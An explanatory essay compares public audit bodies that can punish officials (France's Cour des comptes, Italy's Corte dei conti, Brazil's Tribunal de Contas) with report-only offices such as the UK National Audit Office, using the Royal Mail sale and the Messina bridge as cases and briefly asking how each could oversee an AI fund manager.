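# Courts of accounts that can punish and audit offices that only report: which could check an AI fund manager

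## Two kinds of public audit body

A supreme audit institution is the national body that audits the government's money independently of the government. Britain has the National Audit Office, France the Cour des comptes, Italy the Corte dei conti and Brazil the Tribunal de Contas da União. Almost every state has one, and the *Members* page of their world association, the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), lists 195 full members.

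Public auditors do three kinds of work. In a financial audit, they check whether an organisation's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. In a compliance audit, they check whether officials raised and spent money as the law and the budget required. In a performance audit, they ask whether the spending achieved its purpose at a reasonable cost. At a state pension fund, a financial auditor would test whether the fund values its assets correctly, a compliance auditor would check whether the managers bought only what the fund's rules allow, and a performance auditor would ask whether the returns justified the fees and the risk.

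Almost all audit bodies have the right to do this work. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit bodies in developing countries, collected answers from 166 institutions for its *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023*. Only a handful reported legal limits on any of the three audits, and 96% had a mandate to audit state-owned enterprises, according to the chapter *SAIs are responsive to emerging issues, but struggle to strategically engage*. Audit bodies differ far more in what they can do once they find something wrong.

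### Ruling on a person's liability

Suppose auditors find that an official paid a contractor twice and never got the money back. In one group of countries, the auditors publish the finding, a committee of parliament may question the ministry about it, and the government decides whether to discipline anyone. If the auditors suspect a crime, they pass the file to prosecutors. In the other group, the case can go to judges inside the audit body, who can order the official to pay a fine or repay the loss. Lawyers call this personal duty to pay "financial liability".

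A court of accounts is a supreme audit institution that can rule on a person's liability. A report-only audit office examines and reports, usually to parliament, and cannot punish or annul. Miller (2024), a senior auditor at the French Cour des comptes, makes the same distinction. He calls an audit body "jurisdictional" when it carries out all the ordinary audits and the law also empowers it to rule on liability for irregularities or mismanagement. For him, the ruling must be binding, because a body that only proposed decisions "would not quite be a court", and the principles that INTOSAI adopted for judicial audit bodies in 2019 reflect that view. His colleague Denis Gettliffe adds in *The seven essential benefits from the exercise of SAIs with jurisdictional functions* that the sanction must come at the end of adversarial proceedings, in which the official can contest the case.

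Neither an audit body's name nor its membership of the judiciary is a reliable guide to whether it can hold officials personally liable. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's budget, cannot hold any official liable, despite its name. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by IDI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that only some of the bodies that impose personal liability belong to the judiciary. Most of them keep their auditors and judges in separate parts of the organisation, and a case may start either from an audit or from an outside referral.

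### The French court of 1807

Audit bodies with judicial powers are the older kind. Miller's *Overview of the different models of SAIs* traces their roots back several centuries, to when the officials who collected a ruler's revenue and paid the bills had to justify every transaction in their accounts. Checking the accounts took special skill, so rulers gave the task to a specialised institution. In France, the Revolution abolished the royal chambers of accounts, and in 1807 Napoleon created a single Cour des comptes for the whole country. Jean-Jacques Régis de Cambacérès, one of his closest advisers, recommended a judicial form, arguing that an account is very like a trial, with the person who renders it on one side and the person who receives it on the other.

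Napoleon's government wanted control over the people who handled its cash. For every payment, an authorising officer decided to spend, and a public accountant held the money and paid it out. The court judged the accountants. An accountant who had paid without the proper papers could owe the sum personally, which gave him a strong reason to refuse an irregular order from above. The founding law expressly denied the court jurisdiction over the authorising officers, so it could not judge the ministers and prefects who made the spending decisions.

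That arrangement spread around the Mediterranean as far as the Middle East, to the French- and Portuguese-speaking countries, and to much of the Spanish-speaking world. Courts of accounts now look less at the accountant and more at the manager who took the decision. Portugal merged the two systems of liability in 1971, and France did so in 2023 with what OECD/IDI describe as a unified regime for serious financial misconduct. Miller notes that in most countries members of the government still do not answer to the court of accounts.

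### The British Act of 1866

In Britain, the House of Commons had long voted money for named purposes, but in the mid-nineteenth century it received audited accounts from only some departments and could not tell whether the others had spent their money as intended. The Commons set up a Public Accounts Committee in 1861. The Exchequer and Audit Departments Act of 1866, which William Gladstone promoted as Chancellor of the Exchequer, required every department to produce a yearly account of its spending against the sums Parliament had voted. The Act also merged two older offices into one post, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The holder released money from the Exchequer as comptroller, only within the limits Parliament had set, and examined the departments' accounts as auditor, reporting on them to the Commons.

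The Commons already had power over ministers, who sat in front of it and depended on its votes, so it needed reliable information rather than a court. OECD/IDI note that the design of an audit body usually reflects the priorities of the time when it was created, including views on the balance between the branches of government. The two founding cases fit this well. The emperor already controlled the executive and wanted his cashiers to fear a judge, while Parliament wanted to control the executive and asked for an expert to read the accounts on its behalf.

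*Characteristics of Different External Audit Systems* (2004), published by DFID, then the British ministry for development aid, describes a Westminster model that still resembles the chain of 1866. Parliament authorises the spending, departments produce annual accounts, the audit body audits them, and a dedicated parliamentary committee reviews the reports. Ireland, Denmark and most Commonwealth countries follow this model, and Miller counts the United States and Scandinavia in the same family.

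The weak point of a report-only office is that it relies on others to act on its findings. Drawing on assessments of countries' public finance systems, IDI found that parliaments held in-depth hearings on audit reports in only 21% of countries and minimal hearings in another 30%. In the remaining half or so, parliament apparently called no responsible official to a hearing. A court of accounts can reach its own judgment whether or not parliament acts.

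### The German board

Handbooks usually add a third type, the collegiate or board model. The standard example is Germany's Bundesrechnungshof (Federal Court of Audit). Its members decide jointly, whereas a British-style office has a single head who signs the reports. The German constitution gives the members the independence of judges, but they have no power to judge anyone. According to Miller, the model spread from Germany into Central and Eastern Europe. DFID also lists the Netherlands, Argentina, Japan, Indonesia and the Republic of Korea under this model.

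A board of this kind sends its reports to parliament and leaves the consequences to others, so it belongs with the report-only offices if audit bodies are classified by whether they can hold officials personally liable. Its members decide collectively, which may make it harder to capture or intimidate than a body with one head, but this gives it no extra power over an official who has wasted money. OECD/IDI therefore treat the board as a derivative of the other two models.

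### How many audit bodies can judge

The best current estimate is that about fifty public audit bodies have jurisdictional powers. INTOSAI Journal's *Supreme Audit Institutions with Jurisdictional Powers* (2024) put the share at about 25% of the bodies represented in INTOSAI, or about 49 of its 195 full members, and Miller's figure is "some fifty countries".

Survey figures are lower. In IDI's 2023 report, 21% of the bodies that replied had a judicial mission, or roughly 35 of 166. In the survey behind IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020*, 18% of respondents described themselves as following the judicial model. The two percentages don't show growth, because having a judicial mission is different from following a judicial model. A British-style office may have acquired a power to sanction without changing its model.

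The membership of JURISAI, the association of judicial audit bodies, is an unreliable count of the audit bodies that can judge. INTOSAI formally recognised JURISAI at its 2025 congress, and on 30 October of that year JURISAI's general assembly admitted ten newcomers, bringing the total to 43 members (Lecaron, *JURISAI is Now an Associated Entity of INTOSAI!*). Only five of the ten became full members. The other five, including the audit bodies of China, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, joined as associates or observers, grades that JURISAI offers to institutions without judicial functions (Du, *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV*). The 43 therefore include some bodies that cannot judge and exclude any court of accounts that has not joined.

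### Three powers that need not go together

The labels are useful for a first sorting, but they cover institutions that work very differently. Some courts of accounts order compensation for the damage, some impose fines, and some do either, depending on the case. Morocco's court can punish any breach of a management rule, and Senegal's law lists "squandering" as an offence. Miller reports that most of these courts issue a few dozen rulings, while Italy's issues several hundred and Brazil's several thousand. Some are not separate institutions. Timor-Leste's member of JURISAI is its Court of Appeal, and Cameroon's audit body is a chamber of the Supreme Court.

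Imitation adds to the confusion, because countries that copied a foreign design often keep it after the original has changed. OECD/IDI cite an unnamed audit body that still applies a rule it copied from Britain, under which the auditor general serves until retirement, although Britain moved to a single ten-year term in 2011.

It helps to set the labels aside and ask about three powers one by one. An audit body may be able to punish a person, by a fine or an order to repay. It may be able to block an act, either through prior review, a check of legality that the act must pass before it takes effect, or through a freezing order, which suspends an act or contract while the audit court examines it. And it may have a duty to report to parliament. States have combined these powers in most of the possible ways:

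| Audit body | Punish a person | Block an act | Report to parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | Only the release of money that Parliament has not voted | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes, mainly by prior review | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes, mainly by freezing orders | Yes |

Britain's office cannot punish anyone, but it has a small blocking power because the Comptroller and Auditor General still does the comptroller's half of the job, which dates from 1866. Chile is harder to classify. DFID placed it in the Westminster group, but Chile's constitution lets its national audit office, the Contraloría, review government decrees in advance and judge the accounts of people who handle public property.

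The boundary has also been moving. *Overview of Supreme Audit Institution (SAI) Models*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), observes that parliamentary-model offices are increasingly gaining powers to levy sanctions and surcharges (orders that a person repay unlawful or lost public money). South Africa and Thailand are the usual examples, and INTOSAI Journal adds Latvia. In the same issue, however, the Latvian office describes a practice of recovering losses and states that it has no right to punish officials who break the law. Whether Latvia now belongs among the fifty depends on whether recovering a loss counts as a ruling on liability, and lists may well differ on that.

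### A fund manager that is not a person

An AI fund manager is an AI system that chooses and executes a fund's investments within a mandate that people have set. If a state put one in charge of a public fund, both kinds of audit body would have difficulty checking it. A court of accounts judges people and could not fine the system for a ruinous trade, so the judges would have to look for a responsible human among those who wrote the mandate, approved the system or supervised it. A report-only office does not need to find a culprit, but it depends on someone who can explain the decision to parliament, and its report might come out months after the trade, when the system had already made thousands more.

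## Finding and reporting at the UK National Audit Office

Before a government department receives its cash, the National Audit Office checks that Parliament has authorised the payment. After the department has spent the money, the office audits the accounts and may examine whether the department spent it well. The legal powers belong to the head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (the Comptroller), under Acts of Parliament passed in 1866, 1983, 2000 and 2011.

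### Releasing the money

Most tax revenue flows into the Consolidated Fund, the government's current account at the Bank of England, and most departments draw their cash from it. The Act of 1866 still governs how money leaves the fund. The National Audit Office described the process in its reply to a *Request for information about ‘Credit to Bank of England’* (2024). The Treasury asks the office to authorise a particular payment by granting a "credit". Staff check that the payment falls within the relevant statute before approving the request, and only then can the Treasury send payment instructions to the Bank. At the end of each working day, the Comptroller or one of his directors signs a statement of the day's credits, which the office sends to the Bank as confirmation.

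Most accounts of the British model omit this step, although it is a power to withhold money. HM Treasury's *Consolidated Fund Annual Report and Account 2025-26* (2026) shows £915.8 billion leaving the fund in the year, including about £13 billion of advances and transfers within government.

The power is narrow, however. For some payments, the statutory provision *Payments from certain Exchequer accounts* (2021) states that the Comptroller "shall" grant a credit when the Treasury requests one, so he seems unable to refuse a lawful payment that he thinks unwise. He approves transfers of cash to departments but has no say over the contracts they then sign. The health department drew £185 billion in 2025-26, and he did not have to approve any of its purchases. When the government sells an asset, it receives money, so there is no payment for him to approve.

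### Auditing the accounts

Each department prepares yearly accounts, which the Comptroller audits under the *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000*. The Act gives him access at all reasonable times to any document relating to those accounts.

He then gives two opinions, which the National Audit Office sets out in *CAG audit opinion* (2016). The first is on whether the accounts are free from material misstatement and, in most cases, give a "true and fair" view of the body's finances. The second is on regularity, meaning whether the transactions had the authority of Parliament or of another body entitled to give it. A department with accurate accounts could still fail on regularity if it paid a grant that no law allowed.

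If the Comptroller finds a serious problem, he signs the accounts but qualifies his opinion, stating what is wrong with them. A qualified opinion embarrasses the department and gives Parliament a reason to ask questions, but it does not cancel any payment or penalise any official. A department can keep receiving qualified opinions for many years. Successive Comptrollers qualified their opinion on the regularity of benefit spending every year from 1988-89 into the 2020s because of fraud and error.

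### Examining value for money

The *National Audit Act 1983* gave the Comptroller an explicit power to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a public body has used its resources. British auditors call such a performance audit a value-for-money examination. The power covers government departments and any other body whose accounts he audits by law. He may not question the merits of a policy objective.

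The Comptroller decides whether, when and how often to carry out these examinations, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016). The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 added a duty to consider proposals from the Public Accounts Committee, though he does not have to accept them. The Act also replaced the older rules on how he is appointed and how his office is funded.

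For an examination of this kind, the Comptroller has a right to see all the documents he reasonably requires that the audited body holds or controls, and he can demand explanations from whoever holds them. If a department has relied on a bank, the auditors can read everything the bank sent to the department, but this section of the Act does not give them access to the bank's own files. The section also sets no penalty for an official who refuses, so the Comptroller would presumably have to complain to Parliament or go to court.

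### The hearing and the reply

The Comptroller may report the results to the House of Commons. The Public Accounts Committee can then call witnesses. The most important is usually the accounting officer, the senior official who answers personally to Parliament for a body's spending. In a government department, this is normally the permanent secretary, the top civil servant. James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary, signed a statement in the Consolidated Fund's accounts that he was "personally responsible and accountable to Parliament" for how the fund was managed.

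After the hearing, the committee usually publishes conclusions and recommendations. The government answers them in a Treasury minute, and ministers can reject any recommendation. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2016) is one of a series of progress reports on the recommendations that ministers accepted. Crossrail, the London railway project, went through the whole cycle in 2014. The auditors reported, the committee heard witnesses on 9 April and published its report on 23 July, and the government then replied point by point.

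### Pressure without penalties

British auditors could once surcharge local councillors for unlawful spending, but the National Audit Office cannot surcharge the officials it audits. It relies mainly on the accounting officer's personal answerability.

The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, tells accounting officers to check that spending is lawful, proper, good value and feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with a project that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. Once the minister signs it, the accounting officer must carry out the decision and the minister answers for it. The accounting officer sends the papers to the Comptroller, who normally passes them to the committee. In 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer asked for a direction before paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company. The ministers signed, and the charity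 closed within days of receiving the money.

Unlike most of these pressures, the ministerial direction takes effect before the money is spent. Like Napoleon's public accountants, a British accounting officer has a personal reason to refuse an irregular order, but the officer fears having to defend the decision in public rather than having to repay the money.

Newspapers report the Comptroller's findings, and a department may change course to avoid the coverage. If auditors find signs of a crime or a breach of financial rules, they can pass the evidence to the police or a regulator, who decide whether to act.

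### The Royal Mail sale

In October 2013 the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills sold 60% of Royal Mail, the national postal company, on the stock market. Investors paid 330 pence a share, or £1.98 billion in total. The government kept 30% of the shares and gave 10% to the company's employees.

The Comptroller published *The Privatisation of Royal Mail* (2014) on 1 April, less than six months after the sale. His staff had collected the evidence in January and February. They read the advice to ministers, the valuations, the records of investors' bids and the contracts with the banks, and interviewed key people at the department, the Treasury, Royal Mail and the advisers.

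The department had hired the investment bank Lazard as its independent adviser and a group of other banks, with Goldman Sachs and UBS as coordinators, to find buyers. The banks used a method called book-building. The seller announces a price range, investors bid for shares within it, and the seller then fixes one price for everybody. The auditors set out how estimates of the price had moved:

| 2013 | Source of the price | Pence per share |
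|---|---|---|
| Summer | Coordinating banks' valuation | 265 to 365 |
| August | The same banks, allowing for a long strike | 190 to 265 |
| Early September | Offers from 17 large investors, even if there was a strike | 250 |
| 12 September | Valuations by the banks' research analysts | 300 to 510 |
| 27 September | Official price range | 260 to 330 |
| October | Sale price | 330 |
| 11 October | Close of the first day's trading | 455 |

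Royal Mail's workers were about to vote on a strike, and the department feared that a strike would wreck the sale. It therefore set the bottom of the price range close to the 250 pence that the 17 investors had offered. By the end of the first day of bidding, financial institutions wanted 3.6 times the shares on offer to them at the top price, and by the end of the process they wanted 24 times the shares on offer.

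On 3 October the department asked the banks whether it could raise the price range. They replied that it could add at most 20 pence, which might bring in another £120 million, but they and Lazard advised against it. Investors would have had 48 hours to withdraw their bids, and a change made after 4 October would have coincided with the result of the strike ballot. The shares closed their first day of trading 125 pence above the sale price, giving buyers a gain of £750 million on the 600 million shares sold.

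The auditors traced the low price mainly to the price range. Once a seller has announced a top price, bidders have little reason to reveal that they would pay more, so the department had given up much of the competition on price before bidding began. They also criticised the advisers' incentives, because Lazard's were tied solely to completing a sale. They concluded that the department had met its main objective of selling the shares before the next election but "could have achieved better value for the taxpayer". They did not estimate how much a better sale would have raised.

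Both sides used the report on the day it came out. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said in *Royal Mail privatisation* (2014) that the department had "undersold the taxpayer". The government said in the Commons that the auditors had confirmed the success of its key objectives (Parallel Parliament, *Royal Mail*, 2014).

The committee's hearing on 30 April, published as *Oral evidence* (2014), shows what personal answerability means in practice. Hodge asked Martin Donnelly, the department's accounting officer, whether he had tried to make the favoured investors promise to keep their shares. The department had wanted stable, long-term owners, but those investors sold almost half of their shares within weeks. Donnelly admitted that he had not, because his advisers had told him doing so would lower the price.

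Hodge then turned to Lazard. A separate arm of the bank had bought 6 million shares, sold them in the first week and made about £8 million for its clients. She told Donnelly that "the buck stops with you as accounting officer". When a colleague asked whether she was accusing him of doing something wrong, she said she was not. Donnelly told the committee that he had been careful not to give Lazard incentives that might skew its advice, but this is hard to reconcile with the auditors' account of those incentives.

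Committee members also disagreed with each other about whether the taxpayer had lost anything. The hearing ended without a finding, and the committee does not seem to have published a report on the sale.

Another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee, questioned the ministers Vince Cable and Michael Fallon and reported on 11 July 2014. Its chair, Adrian Bailey, spoke of the committee's concern that the low price had cost the taxpayer "around a billion pounds". That is more than the £750 million first-day gain, and both figures assume that the government could have sold all the shares at a price the market reached only after the sale. The banks had advised that, once bidding had started, the government could hope for at most an extra £120 million. The avoidable loss probably lies between £120 million and the two higher figures.

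The government replied on 23 October in *Royal Mail privatisation* (2014). The trade site Post & Parcel reported in *UK Government tells Parliament it achieved “value” in Royal Mail sell-off* that the government insisted it had achieved value for money and said it intended to keep its remaining 30% stake. The government elected in 2015 sold that stake within months.

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty or lost their job over the sale. Fallon became Defence Secretary four days after the committee's report. Cable stayed in office until the 2015 election, and Donnelly ran the department until 2016.

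### Whether an audit office is better off without sanctions

The first argument for the report-only model is that officials are more candid with auditors who cannot punish them. An official who might have to repay a loss has good reason to consult a lawyer before meeting the auditors and to put less in writing. In the Royal Mail examination, the auditors obtained the internal advice and interviewed the people who had given it, including advisers outside government whose cooperation may well have been voluntary.

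The auditors could also inquire more widely than a court, because they did not have to show that anybody had broken a rule. They could look at the valuations, the advisers' incentives, the choice of investors and the London properties that went with the company, conclude that a lawful sale had been too cheap, and recommend a better method for the next one. The case fits this argument well, but it cannot show that the same people would have been less frank if they had faced a fine.

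The main objection to the office is that it relies on others to act on its findings, and the Royal Mail case supports this. The department's ministers judged their own sale a success, and their judgment stood. There is also some evidence that departments forget auditors' advice. After the sale of the rail company Railtrack in 1996, the National Audit Office recommended that departments keep the freedom to change a price range during the bidding. In 2013 the department prepared for such a change but followed its advisers and left the range alone. The auditors said in 2014 that the issues were not new and that the lessons of earlier privatisations "should not be forgotten".

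A threat of personal liability probably would not have produced a higher price. Donnelly's defence was that he had followed professional advice, and an official who feared a fine would have had even more reason to do so. The objection is stronger when officials are careless or dishonest, because the prospect of a fine might change what they do.

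## Stopping a contract or decision in Italy and Brazil

The National Audit Office reported on the Royal Mail sale almost six months after investors had bought the shares. Italy's Corte dei conti (the Corte) and Brazil's Tribunal de Contas da União (the Tribunal) can step in before the money is spent. In Italy, many important government acts have no effect until the Corte has checked that they are lawful. Brazilian agencies don't need the Tribunal's approval before they act, but it can order them to stop.

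### Italy's prior review

Rivosecchi (2026), in *Stato costituzionale e separazione dei poteri alla prova della riforma*, traces prior review to Cavour, who presented a bill for a court of accounts in 1852, before the Italian state existed, when he was finance minister in Turin. Cavour wanted a single body of judges, whom the government could not remove, to check spending before and after it happened. Article 100 of today's constitution gives the Corte the power of prior review.

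The Corte examined a very wide range of acts in advance until 1994, when Parliament cut the list sharply to speed up the administration. The consolidated text in Certifico's *L. 14 gennaio 1994 n. 20 Consolidato* (2022) limits the review "exclusively" to listed acts, beginning with measures that follow a cabinet decision and also including large state contracts. *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026), the reform known as Law 1 of 2026, reworded the contracts entry to cover works, services and supplies above the thresholds in the procurement code, currently about €5.4 million for works and €140,000 for a ministry's supplies.

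The ministry sends the act and its supporting papers to one of the Corte's control offices. If the magistrates there find it lawful, they stamp it with a *visto* (approval) and enter it in a register, and the act takes effect. If they have doubts, they ask the ministry for explanations. If the answers do not satisfy them, the case goes to a panel of the Corte, which hears the ministry and grants or refuses the *visto*. The Corte has sixty days for the whole process, not counting up to thirty days spent waiting for the ministry's answers.

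The panel rules only on legality. It cannot refuse a lawful contract on the grounds that the price is poor, which is the kind of criticism the British auditors made of the Royal Mail sale.

If the Corte refuses to register an act, the act has no effect. The ministry can drop it, or correct the faults and submit it again. The cabinet can also resolve that the act must go ahead in the public interest, except in a few cases, such as spending beyond the budget. If the Corte still objects, it registers the act "with reservation" and reports this to Parliament. The act then takes effect, and the ministers answer for it politically. This resembles the British ministerial direction, except that the objection comes from an outside body.

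### When the Corte does not reply

Even before 2026, an act took effect if the Corte let the deadline pass, but it did not count as registered, so the officials who had signed it lacked the protection that registration gave. Italian officials are liable for losses that they cause intentionally or by gross negligence. Under the older text of *L. 14 gennaio 1994, n. 20* (1994), officials could not be found grossly negligent over a registered act, but only on the points that the magistrates had considered.

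Law 1 of 2026 changed both rules. If the Corte does not rule on an act by the deadline, the act now counts as registered "for all purposes", including the exclusion of liability. This protection also covers documents that the act refers to or attaches, if they form its logical and legal basis. For contracts under the National Recovery and Resilience Plan, Italy's EU-funded investment programme, the law makes the deadlines strictly binding and lets the Corte refuse only by a reasoned decision.

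If a ministry submits a €50 million contract and the understaffed control office never opens the file, the contract takes effect under both the old rule and the new one. Under the old rule, a prosecutor at the Corte could later pursue an official who had been grossly careless in preparing the contract. Under the new rule, the prosecutor would have to prove intent.

Rivosecchi accepts that registration can reasonably protect an official who carries out a registered act. He objects that, under the new wording, the protection no longer depends on what the magistrates examined. A contract may lead to dozens of later decisions, and if it is vague about how officials should carry it out, nobody will have checked those decisions. Officials could then escape liability for conduct that the Corte never reviewed.

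The 2026 law also lets public bodies ask the Corte for an opinion on a specific case worth at least €1 million under the recovery plan. If the Corte does not answer within thirty days, the law treats it as having agreed with the solution the body proposed, and an official who follows that solution cannot be guilty of gross negligence. Foà (2026), in *La riforma della Corte dei conti e della responsabilità amministrativa*, expects a rush of requests for opinions. He argues that tacit consent may suit an administrative office but makes no sense for judges, who must give reasons for their decisions.

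### The Messina Strait bridge

Italian governments have planned a bridge between Sicily and the mainland for more than half a century. On 6 August 2025 CIPESS, the committee of ministers that approves major public investments, adopted a resolution approving the final design and committing about €13.5 billion.

The Corte's control office asked for clarifications in September. Pietro Ciucci, chief executive of Stretto di Messina, the state-owned company that is to build the bridge, insisted in *Ponte Stretto, AD Ciucci* (2025) that this was not a rejection. On 29 October the panel refused to register the resolution, which therefore had no legal force, Ferrovie.it reported. L'Indipendente's *Dalla Corte dei Conti una nuova bocciatura al Ponte sullo Stretto* (2025) covered a second refusal in mid-November, of a decree changing the company's concession.

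The Corte filed its reasons for the first refusal on 27 November. Giustizia Insieme's *Il ponte sullo stretto* (2025) summarises three main grounds.

The first concerned the European Union's Habitats Directive. A technical commission had found that the bridge would harm protected sites. A state may still build in such a case, but only if it has no alternative and can show imperative reasons of overriding public interest. In April 2025 the cabinet had adopted a report stating that the bridge met these conditions. According to the Corte, the government had not compared how the alternatives would affect the protected sites, and had simply asserted in the report that the bridge was the only way to meet the need. No technical body had backed the claim of overriding public interest. The government replied that the cabinet's decision was political and so outside the review. The magistrates rejected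 this because the decision rested on a technical assessment of environmental harm.

The next ground was procurement law. A consortium had won the original tender, under which private investors were to provide much of the money. That plan collapsed in 2012, and the state now intended to pay for everything. The tender had also required the winner to advance between 10% and 20% of the cost. The consortium offered 15%, and a 2009 agreement cut this to 10%, with an option to go down to 5%. Article 72 of the EU's procurement directive requires a new tender if a contract is changed in a way that would have attracted other bidders. The directive also limits price increases to 50% of the original value in some cases, but the Corte could not check whether the increase was within this limit because parts of the cost were only estimates, including €787 million of works.

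Finally, the government had approved the financial plan without involving the transport regulator, even though the plan included the tolls. The Corte listed further faults more briefly. Giustizia Insieme reports that the procurement fault was enough by itself to justify a refusal.

The cabinet could have insisted on registration with reservation. Foà argues that this would have increased the ministers' exposure, since they would have been acting against facts the Corte had already established. The cabinet chose instead to correct the papers, which meant starting almost from scratch, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025).

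Meanwhile, a government draft decree of January 2026 would have limited the next review to the CIPESS resolution on the financial plan and excluded the connected acts, Prima Pagina News reported in *Ponte sullo Stretto, bozza dl* (2026). In *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto*, Foà described this as the controlled party limiting the powers of its controller.

The government's March decree set out a procedure for meeting the Corte's objections and let the government submit an agreement between the ministries, the two regions and the companies involved without the usual decree approving it. The Corte dei conti (2026) received the agreement on 27 April and registered it on 15 May, but warned that every future agreement must come with a formal approval.

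In *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci “La delibera del Cipess*, Ciucci told the news agency Italpress that the company had thought the regulator's opinion unnecessary but had obtained it because the Corte asked. The opinion was favourable. The company also asked the public works council for a new opinion to replace an outdated one. In August 2026 the cabinet approved a new public-interest resolution under the Habitats Directive, according to Teleborsa's *Ponte Stretto, MIT*.

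It is still unsettled whether a new tender is needed. CanaleSicilia's *Ponte sullo Stretto, il progetto definitivo torna all’esame del Cipess* (2026) reported in September that Brussels had neither ruled officially nor opened infringement proceedings. In Tempostretto's *Ponte sullo Stretto, risponde la società*, the company claims that European Commission statements on 4 August confirm that the increase is within 50% and needs no new tender. The company has an interest in that reading, and the Corte will have to reach its own view.

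In late November 2026 the Corte's president, Guido Carlino, said that no new resolution had arrived (Tempostretto's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Carlino*). On 2 December the infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, said the project still had to go through both CIPESS and the Corte, and he expected both steps early in 2027 (StrettoWeb's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini svela i tempi a Porta a Porta*, 2026). The refusal has delayed the project by more than a year and made the government do work that European law required from the start. Prosecutors in Rome have been investigating alleged attempts to steer the Corte's original decision (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Dal decreto alla bocciatura della Corte dei conti*).

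### Brazil's power to suspend

Brazil once had a system like Italy's. Under its 1946 constitution, a government contract was not complete until the Tribunal had registered it. The 1967 constitution abolished that requirement, and the Tribunal now acts on audits and complaints, which often come from losing bidders.

Article 71 of Brazil's 1988 Constitution treats acts and contracts differently. An act here is a decision by the administration alone, such as a call for tenders or a grant. If the Tribunal finds an act illegal, it gives the agency a deadline to correct it, normally up to fifteen days. If the agency does not comply, the Tribunal suspends the act and informs both houses of Congress.

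A signed contract also gives rights to a private company, and Congress has the first power to suspend it. Congress does this directly and asks the government to take the necessary steps. If neither Congress nor the government acts within ninety days, the Tribunal "shall decide" the matter. Lawyers disagree about whether this allows the Tribunal to suspend the contract itself. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Tribunal could not annul or suspend a contract, but could order the agency that had signed it to annul it.

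These rules were too slow for a tender that was about to close, and Article 71 does not mention interim orders. The Tribunal's own rules of procedure allow them in urgent cases if public funds face serious harm or if a final ruling would come too late to be useful. A single member can issue a freezing order without first hearing the agency, and the full Tribunal then reviews it.

A bidder challenged this power after the Tribunal suspended a tender. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge on 19 November 2003 in MS 24.510. It recognised that the Tribunal has a general power to issue freezing orders to prevent losses and to protect the effect of its later decisions. Justice Celso de Mello reasoned that a constitution that gives a body a task also gives it the means to carry it out.

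The ruling made the ninety-day rule less important in practice. The Tribunal can freeze a tender before there is a contract, so it does not have to wait for Congress. It typically issues dozens of freezing orders a year, covering purchases worth billions of reais. It can also use them outside procurement. In the Banco Master case, one of its members threatened an order affecting the central bank's liquidation of a private bank.

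The Tribunal can use this power quickly. In April 2022 the education ministry's development fund was preparing to buy up to 3,850 school buses for about R$2 billion. On 2 April the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* reported that the fund might overpay by as much as R$732 million. The bidding opened on 5 April, and that day Walton Alencar Rodrigues, a member of the Tribunal, let it continue but forbade the fund to confirm the result until the Tribunal had ruled. He did not need to establish who had set the prices or whether anyone was at fault.

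### How long each route takes

| Route | Who stops the act | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, prior review | The Corte, by refusing registration | Up to 60 days, plus up to 30 for the ministry's answers |
| Brazil, an illegal act | The Tribunal, if the agency does not comply | Up to 15 days to comply |
| Brazil, a signed contract | Congress | 90 days before the Tribunal may decide |
| Brazil, a freezing order | One member of the Tribunal | The same day, if necessary |

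The first bridge refusal came 84 days after the resolution, and the written reasons followed 29 days later. The later agreement, which raised fewer problems, passed in 18 days. In Brazil the freeze is quick but the final ruling takes longer. Under the 2021 procurement law, the agency has 10 working days to reply, and the Tribunal then has 25 working days to rule on a suspended tender. It can extend that deadline once, by another 25 working days.

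Italy delays every act on the list, including the lawful ones, whereas Brazil delays only the purchases that somebody has questioned. However, Brazil's Tribunal can miss a bad contract that nobody reports. The Corte had a power closer to Brazil's, to examine procedures still in progress. According to Pubusa's *Le modifiche alla disciplina della Corte dei conti*, a 2023 decree removed the recovery plan from the scope of that power. The 2026 law instructs the government to limit such checks further, to cases where Parliament, the government or the body concerned asks for them.

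Sixty days is short compared with the life of a bridge, but it is far too long to wait to buy shares, whose price can change within seconds. Even a same-day order would usually arrive after the trade. Either method could apply more easily to the decision that sets up a fund or to the contract with its manager.

### The auditor as co-manager

An audit body that can block a decision in effect helps make that decision. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, raised this objection immediately after the bridge refusal, calling it the latest judicial "invasion" of choices belonging to the government and Parliament (Brugarino (2025), in *Ponte sullo Stretto bocciato dalla Corte dei Conti*).

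The grounds for that refusal give the charge little support. The Corte found that the government had skipped steps that European or Italian law required. It did not say that Italy should not have a bridge, or that €13.5 billion was too much. The line between law and policy is less clear in the Habitats part of the ruling, where the magistrates judged whether the government had studied the alternatives well enough, since a government that wants to build will tend to think it has.

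Foà thinks the greater danger comes from the 2026 reform. When the Corte advises an agency on a particular contract and later judges the officials who signed it, it is judging a decision it helped to make. He also points out that Parliament has now expanded prior review in the name of efficiency, the same reason it gave for cutting it in 1994.

The counterargument is that losses are easier to prevent than to recover. Pierantonio Zanettin, one of the senators who presented the reform, told the Senate that the Corte should guide officials before a loss occurs, because claims made years later have little chance of recovering the money. Foà quotes him but gives no figures, and Zanettin was arguing for a law that also caps what a negligent official must repay. His point is still strong for large sums, since no official could repay even 1% of the bridge's cost.

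That argument supports review only when the Corte carries it out. If the Corte misses its deadline, a bad contract goes ahead and the officials behind it are safe from a claim for gross negligence. The state then loses its chance to prevent the damage and most of its chance to recover the money.

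## Fining public managers in France since 2023

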